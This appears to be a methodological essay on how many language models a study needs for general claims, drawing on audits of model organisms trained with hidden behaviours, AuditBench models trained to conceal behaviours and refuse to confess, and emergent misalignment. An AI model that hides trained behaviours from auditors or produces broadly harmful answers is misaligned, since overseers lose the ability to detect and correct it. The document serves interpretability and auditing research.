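Seven recipes for each of three behaviours, applied to two base models (OLMo and Google's Gemma 3 1B), produce 42 models. Another 14 models come from repeating the CakeBake recipes on OLMo with the training data in new orders, and five more come from repeating submarine recipes with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

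The researchers also trained 96 students, which are models that learn by imitating a teacher's answers. Each student started from the other base model. Most teachers were the trained models, but six were ordinary models that were only instructed to show the behaviour. The main results cover 87 students, because one wrote incoherent text and eight had teachers whose behaviour was too easy to spot from their ordinary answers.

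The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the length of training for each recipe to match the strength of the behaviour across the models. Otherwise, a method might seem to work better on one recipe only because that recipe had produced a stronger behaviour. The match is approximate, and among the ItalianFood models on OLMo, the one with the highest rate shows the behaviour about 1.6 times as often as the one with the lowest.

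### Activation oracles and the logit lens

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain words about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train one by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on the base model's activity. They then apply the oracle, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of the base model.

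Szablewski and colleagues gave each model organism and an earlier reference model the same 20 prompts, none related to the behaviour. They subtracted the reference model's activity from the organism's and gave the difference to the oracle, which described it many times. Another language model, the investigator, read 250 of these descriptions and guessed what behaviour the training had added. Two judges who knew the answer marked the guess, one for the general topic and one for specific details. The score is the share of verdicts that were passes, at whichever of two layers gave the higher share.

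*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct a model's input text and answer from that alone. If the text were about cakes, the oracle could name the topic without detecting anything that training had changed. Using unrelated prompts avoids this problem.

The logit lens applies the model's own output weights to activity in an earlier layer to get a probability for each possible next token, so it needs no second trained model. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the same kind of difference. At each position in a text, a judge marks which of the 100 most probable tokens relate to the behaviour. The score is the total probability of the marked tokens, averaged over positions. If "submarine" had a probability of 0.4 and "naval" 0.2, and no other token was relevant, the score at that position would be 0.6.

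### How much the recipe mattered

The scores differed widely between recipes, and the order of the recipes seldom carried over from one behaviour to another. Changing the base model sometimes changed the order too. With activation oracles and with steering, a method that exaggerates what training changed, OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for ItalianFood but not for CakeBake. Most consistently, integrated DPO had roughly the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour on both base models with those two methods. The logit lens gave one exception to this pattern.

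Even the choice of layer can reverse which model looks easier to interpret. Among OLMo's submarine models, the unmixed DPO model looked much easier in the second-to-last layer, where its logit lens score was 0.101 and the unmixed transcript model's was 0.003. In the last layer, the transcript model scored higher, at 0.687 to the DPO model's 0.208.

Students were harder to interpret than directly trained models. Activation oracles averaged 16.3% on students of trained teachers and 41.1% on the directly trained models. Students of transcript-trained teachers averaged 28.9%, compared with 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that unnatural wording in the fine-tuning data may make directly trained models easy to interpret, and that students avoid this effect because they learn only from their teachers' ordinary answers.

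The 16.3% is an average over 75 students, but they share only 38 teachers and show only three behaviours. The scores fell for all three behaviours on both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points, which is good evidence of a fall for these behaviours. It is weaker evidence about new behaviours. If rises and falls were equally likely, all three scores would move in the same direction by chance one time in four, and either direction would have counted as a finding.

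Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Of eight comparisons on OLMo, the activation oracle score fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two, and stayed about the same in four. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such mixing mostly removed the traces that make model organisms easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues used a larger share of unrelated data than Minder and colleagues had needed, so too little mixing probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

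The need to match behaviour strength may explain some of the differences between models trained by different recipes. The mixed ItalianFood DPO model on OLMo was trained on 256 examples, and the unmixed one on 2,560 examples with a tenth of the learning rate. A difference between those two models could therefore come from the mixing, the learning rate or the length of training. Each comparison also uses only one model per recipe, so for ItalianFood and MilitarySubmarine nobody knows how much two runs of the same recipe would have differed.

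### Equal behaviour in unequal models

Two models can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models. Two CakeBake models each showed the behaviour 71% of the time on their test, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions and the other answered normally. Across the 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the base model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

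Wang and colleagues rightly treat the model as the unit of analysis. If the 19 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.5 to 0.9. But the models cover only three behaviours, and a behaviour that was both easy to read and quick to train would produce some of the correlation by itself.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased medical answers and examined them with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. The lens revealed more of a racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less of a gender bias in models with better conversational ability (−0.40). These results don't contradict each other, because they use different measures of ability, but neither supports a general rule that more capable models are easier to interpret.

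The p-values, both below 0.01, may also be too small. The 163 models in this analysis came from sweeps over training settings, and Wang and colleagues made some of their models by averaging a trained model's weights with the base model's. Versions of the same training run would be closely related, so the number of independent runs is probably well below 163.

### What the 95% intervals describe

Szablewski and colleagues plot a 95% Wilson interval on each activation oracle score. The Wilson formula is a standard one for proportions and assumes independent trials. At each layer, the researchers divided the 20 prompts into four groups and asked the oracle the question in ten wordings, which gave 40 sets of descriptions. Three investigators read each set and two judges marked each answer, which gave 240 verdicts per layer.

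A score of 50% has an interval of about ±6 points if the formula counts all 240 verdicts as independent, but the interval should be about ±15 points if only the 40 sets are independent. Even that may be too narrow, since all ten wordings use the same 20 prompts. The researchers call the intervals nominal and say the intervals don't account for the dependence between verdicts, the reuse of evidence or the choice of the better layer.

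The intervals for steering are sounder. In steering, the researchers add the average activity difference to the model's own activity while it writes, which tends to bring out whatever the training added. An investigator compares the resulting text with normal text and guesses the behaviour, and a grader scores the guess from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model, with five investigators per repetition and three grades per investigator. They used a nested analysis of variance, which treats grades of the same guess, and guesses from the same text, as related.

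Both intervals estimate how much one fixed model's score would change if the researchers generated new descriptions or new text and had them judged. Neither calculation involves training a second model by the same recipe or inventing another recipe. If two bars have intervals that don't overlap, the two trained models probably differ, but the intervals alone cannot show that the difference is due to their recipes.

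### New data orders and new recipes

The 14 repeated CakeBake models help with the first of these gaps. For each of the seven recipes, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the order of the training data. Interpretability scores usually varied little within a recipe, and much less than between recipes.

Their published figures for the behaviour itself agree. The rate of false baking advice had a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points between data orders, which is no more than the standard error of a single measurement. This estimate comes from seven sets of three runs, so it has 14 degrees of freedom. If all the recipes are equally variable, the true standard deviation is probably between 1.5 and 3.3 points, so the small number of runs is not a serious weakness.

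The choice of behaviour is a bigger limitation. CakeBake was generally hard to detect, and scores near zero have little room to vary. Scores for a behaviour that the methods detect about half the time could easily vary more between runs. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other behaviours.

Suppose, though, that data order hardly matters for any behaviour. The result would then hold for other runs of each recipe, but more runs could not show whether it holds for other recipes. All runs of a recipe share its data, its objective and its learning rate, so whatever those do to the score is the same in every run. In a constructed example, let recipes have true average scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and let runs within a recipe vary by 3 points. The average over K recipes with S runs each has variance

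20²/K + 3²/(KS)

The standard error is 20 points for fifty runs of one recipe and 7.6 points for one run of each of seven recipes. The fifty runs would look more precise than they are, because their spread implies a standard error of only 0.4 points.

This calculation treats the recipes as a random sample, an assumption that is easier to defend for seeds. Seeds come from a random number generator, so "all seeds" is a well-defined population. Researchers choose recipes because they are common, convenient or interesting, and six of these seven are three methods with and without mixing. A standard error over the seven would therefore have no clear meaning. It seems better to report the result for each recipe and to consider it a harder test for a method to work on all of them, much as in the bracket study, where researchers held out whole training settings. Szablewski and colleagues similarly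 advise against concluding much from any one model's result.

The data can also be part of the recipe. When the researchers regenerated the submarine training data by another method and matched the behaviour's strength again, the scores were generally lower and the ranking of the recipes changed. So someone who knows only that a recipe was "DPO on submarine examples" can't expect to get the same score.

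### Two base models

The 61 models are fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, 40 from OLMo and 21 from Gemma. If OLMo represents food in an unusually readable way, all the ItalianFood models made from it may inherit that. The study therefore has at most two independent starting points for a claim about language models in general. Even those two are not entirely separate, because the researchers gave Gemma an additional round of training on OLMo's preference data before making most of the Gemma model organisms.

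Comparing recipes within one base model removes the effects shared by all models trained from that base, but the results can still depend on how the recipe and base interact. A recipe might produce models that are easy to interpret when trained from one base and hard to interpret when trained from another. The changed rankings for CakeBake suggest that such interactions exist, but two base models are too few to estimate their size.

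Models trained from the same base usually also share one activation oracle, so any weakness in the oracle affects all their scores. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in a model's activity and information that an oracle can put into words. Low scores for all the CakeBake models on OLMo could therefore reflect their shared oracle's weakness on the topic of cakes. Retraining the oracle would test this.

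Linguists have long had the same problem. Related languages often share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so ten of them are not ten independent cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) contrasts two remedies. One is to sample languages from different families, which discards most of the data and still doesn't make the cases fully independent. The other is to keep all the languages and include their family tree in the analysis. For model organisms, the equivalent would be a regression with terms for the base model and for the teacher, although two families would still be a small sample.

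Researchers who use models with undisclosed origins may first have to work out which models are related. *PhyloLM* (2024) applied tools from genetics to the outputs of language models and recovered the known family tree of five models related to Mistral. The test was small, but it suggests that researchers can sometimes detect shared ancestry without access to the weights.

Minder and colleagues did better on this count, with 33 model organisms from seven base models, but they covered the recipes unevenly. Twenty of the 33 were trained on synthetic documents, and some of the other recipes were used on only one or two base models.

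### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used many behaviours and one base model. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on either transcripts or synthetic documents to give each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They then trained each copy not to confess, either by imitation of good answers or by KTO, which also uses bad ones. These combinations give 56 models. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each one 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, including several interpretability methods.

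The recipe made a large difference. Averaged over tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and imitation, and in 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Each figure comes from 2,912 runs but only 14 models, one for each behaviour. Still, 14 models are much better than three, and researchers can compare the recipes behaviour by behaviour because every behaviour appears with every recipe.

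The training recipe also affected whether interpretability tools helped the agent. They raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained with documents and imitation, but lowered it by almost 4 points on KTO-trained models. Researchers who tested only the first recipe would have concluded that the tools help.

Some of the differences may have other causes. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviours across recipes. They also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all trained by imitation not to confess, and kept those models in the results. The tools could therefore do worse on KTO-trained models partly because they were not tuned on any. One of the study's two detailed success stories involves a model used for tuning. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find that model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with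 1 of 16 without them.

The 56 models are also not fully independent attempts to hide something. The researchers trained the behaviour into an add-on to the base model's weights, froze it, and then trained a second add-on to resist confession. The imitation and KTO versions of a model appear to share the same first add-on, which would mean only 28 separate training runs for the behaviours. Sharing it makes imitation and KTO easier to compare, since the two models in each pair differ in only one respect.

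A mistake in the first version of the benchmark shows how models trained by the same recipe can share a fault. Some of the KTO-trained models kept writing after finishing their answers and invented the user's next message. The researchers traced this to the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Of 2,240 transcripts flagged for the problem, 2,235 came from KTO-trained models. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Retraining with new seeds on the old data would probably have reproduced the fault, and the agreement between runs would have made it look like a property of KTO.

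## What can be concluded from six to twelve models

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model, so most studies of large models use a handful that companies have already trained. Even if each model answers thousands of questions, the small number of models limits the evidence for any claim about language models in general.

### Other questions or other models

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a true statement can mislead a language model when it doesn't apply to the question. For example, a question might ask which film won an award in one year, while the prompt correctly names the winner from another year. Six models answered 959 multiple-choice questions under eight conditions, giving 46,032 answers. On questions that a model could answer correctly without help, adding such a statement made it switch to the misleading answer 29.3% of the time,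 averaged over the six models.

The 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 26.8% to 31.8%. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping groups of related questions while keeping the six models fixed, so it shows how much the average for these six models might change with other questions of the same kind. Five of the models had rates between 16% and 26%, and the sixth, OLMo-2-13B, had a rate of 73%. Without OLMo, the average is 20.6%, far below the interval. The interval is correct for a claim about these six models, but it does not give a range for language models generally.

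### One number per model

The simplest way to test a claim about other models is again a t test on one number per model. With M models in a single group, the standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by √M, and the test has M − 1 degrees of freedom. The six rates in *MISLEADQA* have a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the standard error is 21.7/√6 = 8.9 points. With 5 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 52%, which is nine times as wide as the interval from resampling questions.

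The same six models give much better evidence for a comparison. False statements misled all six more often than true but inapplicable ones did, by 46 points on average. A t test on the six differences gives p of about 0.003, with a confidence interval of 23 to 69 points for the average. The direction is fairly secure, but the size of the difference in another model is very uncertain.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used the model as the unit of analysis throughout. They gave medical exam questions to twelve language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six providers. When they removed the answer choices and asked for a written answer, accuracy fell by 31.3 percentage points on average. They also showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the hidden question, since success might mean the model had seen the question in training.

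They then recalculated their results by resampling questions with the models fixed. Their t statistics and intervals imply these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error from models | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy without answer choices | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Lead of the larger model over the smaller one | 8.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
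| Extra accuracy on questions the model could reconstruct | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The size comparison has only six pairs of models, and their differences range from 0 to 18.7 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the models. In the last comparison, the questions contribute about as much uncertainty as the models, probably because each model could reconstruct only 9% to 27% of the questions, so its accuracy on those is estimated from a few hundred questions.

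A claim about new models and new questions has to account for both sources of error, as the Multi-Bootstrap does. For the last comparison, adding the two variances gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. The estimate of 7.4 points is still more than six standard errors from zero.

To see what happens when the models change, Nananukul and Kejriwal also replaced the larger models from two providers with open-weight ones. The larger models' average lead fell from 8.7 to 7.2 points, which is outside the interval from resampling questions (8.0 to 9.3) but well inside the interval from the six pairs (about 2 to 15). The p-value rose from 0.020 to 0.048. Even the original p-value rose to 0.068 after they corrected for running 13 tests.

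The twelve models may not be twelve independent observations, because two models from the same provider often share training data and methods. A researcher can check how much this matters by averaging the results of the two models before running the test. For the fall in accuracy without answer choices, averaging raises the standard error from 1.4 to 1.8 points, which leaves the fall at about 17 standard errors.

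Nananukul and Kejriwal also suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer choices, but this conclusion has much less support. The two largest falls were in the two medically specialised models, but both are versions of Google's MedGemma, so the evidence comes from one model family.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Some analyses don't reduce easily to one number per model, such as a regression with several predictors. A common alternative is a cluster-robust standard error. The researcher fits the regression to all the rows and calculates each row's residual, the difference between the observed and fitted values. The next step is to add up the residuals within each model, square each sum, and add the squares. For a plain average over N rows, the estimated variance is

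(1/N²) × Σ (sum of the residuals in model g)², summed over the models

If the rows are independent, a model's positive and negative residuals mostly cancel and their sum stays small, but if the model scores above average on nearly every row, they add up to a large total. For a regression slope, the method weights each residual by the predictor before adding. Because it uses these sums, it allows for any pattern of correlation within a model, and the researcher doesn't have to specify one.

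But with six models, the estimate comes from only six squared sums. These tend to be too small, because the regression was fitted to the same six models and so lies closer to them than the true relation does. The estimate is also very noisy, and the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors does not account for this noise.

For a plain average, if the models' scores are normally distributed and every model has the same number of rows, a nominal 5% test gives false positives about 13% of the time with six models and 9% with twelve. Multiplying the variance by M/(M − 1) and using a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom corrects this case, and gives the same result as a t test on the models' averages. The correction is less reliable if some models have many more rows than others, or if a predictor takes only one value per model, because one or two models can then determine the result.

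### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the theoretical threshold with one calculated from the data. To test whether an effect is zero, the researcher:

1. fits the regression with the effect forced to zero, and keeps the fitted values and residuals
2. draws +1 or −1 at random for each model, and multiplies all of that model's residuals by it
3. adds the new residuals to the fitted values, which gives artificial data with no true effect
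4. fits the full regression to the artificial data, and divides the estimated effect by its cluster-robust standard error
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of repeats in which this ratio is at least as large in absolute value as in the real data. All of a model's residuals change sign together, so the artificial data keep the correlation within each model. The cluster-robust standard error may still be too small, but it is then too small in the artificial data as well, so the comparison is fairer.

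Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured how well these methods work on real results. A decision model is a language model built for classification. Given a text and some possible labels, it estimates how likely each label is to be correct. Bodner compared their accuracy with and without various changes to the request. To see how often each method gives a false positive, he gave every class of correct answer a random sign and reversed the differences for all the items in classes with a minus. The average effect was then zero, but items in the same class still resembled one another. A correct test would give a significant result 5% of the time:

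| Method | Significant results at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| Resampling items | 38% to 46% |
| Resampling whole classes (cluster bootstrap) | 8.5% to 8.8% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | about 5% |

The clusters in this calibration were classes of correct answers, such as all the bank customers' messages about a failed top-up, not models. The calibration is still relevant because these methods depend on the number of clusters, their sizes and how strongly the rows within them are correlated. The cluster bootstrap's rate was 8.5% to 8.8% on data with 8 to 20 classes, and just under 6% with 49 or more. But Bodner did not test six clusters, so a study of six models cannot rely on the 5%.

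In the first four of Bodner's ten runs, 25 planned tests passed under their original rules, but after these checks he counted only 15 of them as confirmed.

### Leaving out one model at a time

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, studied language models acting as customer-service agents, which look up orders and issue refunds. They recorded 1,547 trajectories, each one attempt at a task, from six models. After some attempts, the model reviewed the end of its own conversation and could reject the result. The researchers asked whether the benefit of this review depended on how well each model had detected failures in a separate test.

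Each model has one score for detecting failures, so six models give only six scores, however many trajectories each model has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add two analyses to the conventional cluster-robust one. The first is leave-one-model-out testing, which repeats the analysis six times, leaving out a different model each time. A positive coefficient means that the review prevented fewer wrong acceptances in models that were better at detecting failures. The coefficient was 0.18 with all six models and between 0.15 and 0.51 with one left out.

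The coefficient was positive all six times, which may look like six confirmations. But any two of these analyses share four of their five models, so they are bound to give similar results. For a plain average, removing model g from M models gives

(M × average − value for model g)/(M − 1)

Leaving out one model reverses the sign of the average only if that model's value is larger than the total for all the models. An average can therefore keep its sign in every leave-one-out test and still be far from significant.

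The second analysis, the jackknife, turns the leave-one-out results into a standard error. If θ_g is the estimate without model g, and θ̄ is the average of these M estimates, the standard error is

√((M − 1)/M × Σ (θ_g − θ̄)²)

The factor M − 1 is needed because estimates that share most of their models vary much less than independent ones. For a plain average, the formula gives exactly the standard error from the t test. For the agents, it gave a standard error of 0.28, with p = 0.54. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so even with 1,547 trajectories, we can't tell whether the relation is positive or negative.

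Leave-one-model-out results are more useful for finding models with a large influence. In *MISLEADQA*, the average is 20.6% without OLMo, but between 30% and 32% when any other model is left out instead. In a second experiment on the agents, Zhang and colleagues compared a written plan for each task with scrambled text of the same length. Across four models, the plans raised success by 7.2 points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4 based on resampling tasks. That interval supports a claim about these four models on similar tasks. When the researchers left out either of the two models that benefited most, the interval included zero. A t test on the four models' separate effects gives p of about 0.13, so it is much less clear that plans would help other models.

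The same name also describes a test of prediction, in which a held-out model split is repeated so that each model is the test model once. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression on five models, predicted the sixth model's success on each task, and repeated this for each of the six models. Adding the models' scores from the separate ability tests hardly improved the predictions. This kind of test differs from the influence check because a result can stay the same when a model is left out and still fail to predict that model's behaviour.

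### The smallest possible p-value

The number of models limits how small a p-value some tests can give. The sign test counts how many models show an effect in each direction. If both directions were equally likely, n independent models would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give. This is 0.0625 for five models and 0.031 for six, so the test can reach p < 0.05 only with six or more models. The wild cluster bootstrap has the same lower limit when its multipliers are +1 and −1. Bodner used multipliers with six possible values, which allow smaller p-values but add no information about untested models.

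A permutation test that compares two groups of three models cannot give a two-sided p below 0.1, as the earlier medical retraining example showed.

Related models can make agreement look stronger than it is. Bodner found that wrong labels in the examples given to a decision model lowered accuracy in all six of the other models tested (sign test, p = 0.031). Two of the six came from the same company, so counting companies instead of models gives five out of five (p = 0.0625).

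A t test can give a smaller p-value than a sign test because it also uses the sizes of the differences. In the medical study, the larger model did better in five of the six pairs and tied in the other. The sign test ignores the tie and gives 0.0625, while the t test gives 0.020. The lower p-value depends on such differences being roughly normally distributed, and six values are too few to check that.

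### What no failures can show

A researcher may find that a result holds in every held-out model and want to know how often it could fail in others. If a share f of all models are exceptions, the probability of finding none among n randomly chosen models is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Held-out models, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Smallest two-sided sign-test p |
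|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 39% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.002 |
| 12 | 22% | 0.0005 |
| 59 | 5% | below 10⁻¹⁷ |

If all n models agree and n is more than about ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions is approximately 3/n. Twelve models in agreement are very strong evidence that an effect usually goes in one direction, but up to about one model in five could still be an exception. A researcher who wants to say that a safety check works on at least 95% of models would need 59 successes and no failures. Some software reports two-sided bounds, which are higher (52% for five models).

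These bounds also assume a random sample of models, but a set of commercial models is not a random sample. The bounds are therefore best treated as a limit on what can be concluded from the numbers alone, even with ideal sampling.

### A claim that rests on one pretrained model

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an internal cause in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, the study identified a small set of directions in the model's activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

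The study's unit of analysis is the prompt, because repeated answers to the same prompt are correlated. The 27.7% comes from 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. The prompt is the right unit for a claim about how these fine-tuned models would answer other prompts.

The 2,100 answers come from three seeds, with 700 answers each, so for a claim about models the sample size is at most three fine-tuned models, all from the same pretrained one. The random control used only one random set of directions, so its interval doesn't measure how much the result would vary across other random sets.

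With the directions removed, none of the 83 prompts produced a misaligned answer, while the ordinary fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to 58 of them. Seed noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Evidence from other pretrained models is missing. The study also finds that three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in nearly the same internal direction, but all three started from the same Qwen weights, which may be why they share it. It cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing such directions reduced misalignment at two other model sizes, but those models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

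The study explicitly limits its claims to this model, family, size and method of fine-tuning, but its title is more general.

### The objection from cost

Requiring dozens of independently trained models for a general claim would rule out such claims about the largest models, which are often the ones that matter most. It would also push researchers towards small models simply because they take less compute to retrain. These are serious objections to requiring many models for every study, but they don't make results from a few models stronger evidence for a general claim.

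The objection also applies less to evaluations than to training. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $80 on running their twelve models with and without answer choices, and about $105 on the language model that graded the written answers and reconstructed questions. Testing twelve more existing models would not have been expensive, though finding twelve from developers not already in the study would have been harder.

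When a study does need new training, one option is to narrow the claim. A result about one widely used model can be important in itself, and it is enough to show that something can happen. For example, if removing a set of directions prevents misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then the method can work, but showing that it usually works requires testing other models. Narrowing the claim requires no more training, but the title and abstract have to be narrowed too, because many readers will see only those.

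Another option is to show each model separately. Bodner found that adding relevant labelled examples to a request raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points across six decision models, but the effects on individual models ranged from −14.5 to +7.2 points. Someone choosing a model needs the individual figures much more than the average. The same is true of the rates in *MISLEADQA*, which vary so much that estimating the average for similar models to within 5 points would take more than 70 models. With six, it seems better to report each result and try to find out why OLMo differs.

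Researchers can also test the same claim in small models that they retrain many times, as Sellam and colleagues did with 25 versions of BERT. This can show whether a finding holds when the seed changes. Failure in small models is a good reason to doubt a general claim. Success is weaker evidence about large models, which can vary much more between seeds, as Jordan found with the two sizes of BERT.

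Testing a claim about fine-tuning one particular pretrained model requires only new fine-tuning runs, which take far less compute than pretraining. Ten more runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would show how reliably removing the directions prevents misalignment in that model. For a claim about language models in general, one run on each of several unrelated pretrained models would be more informative.
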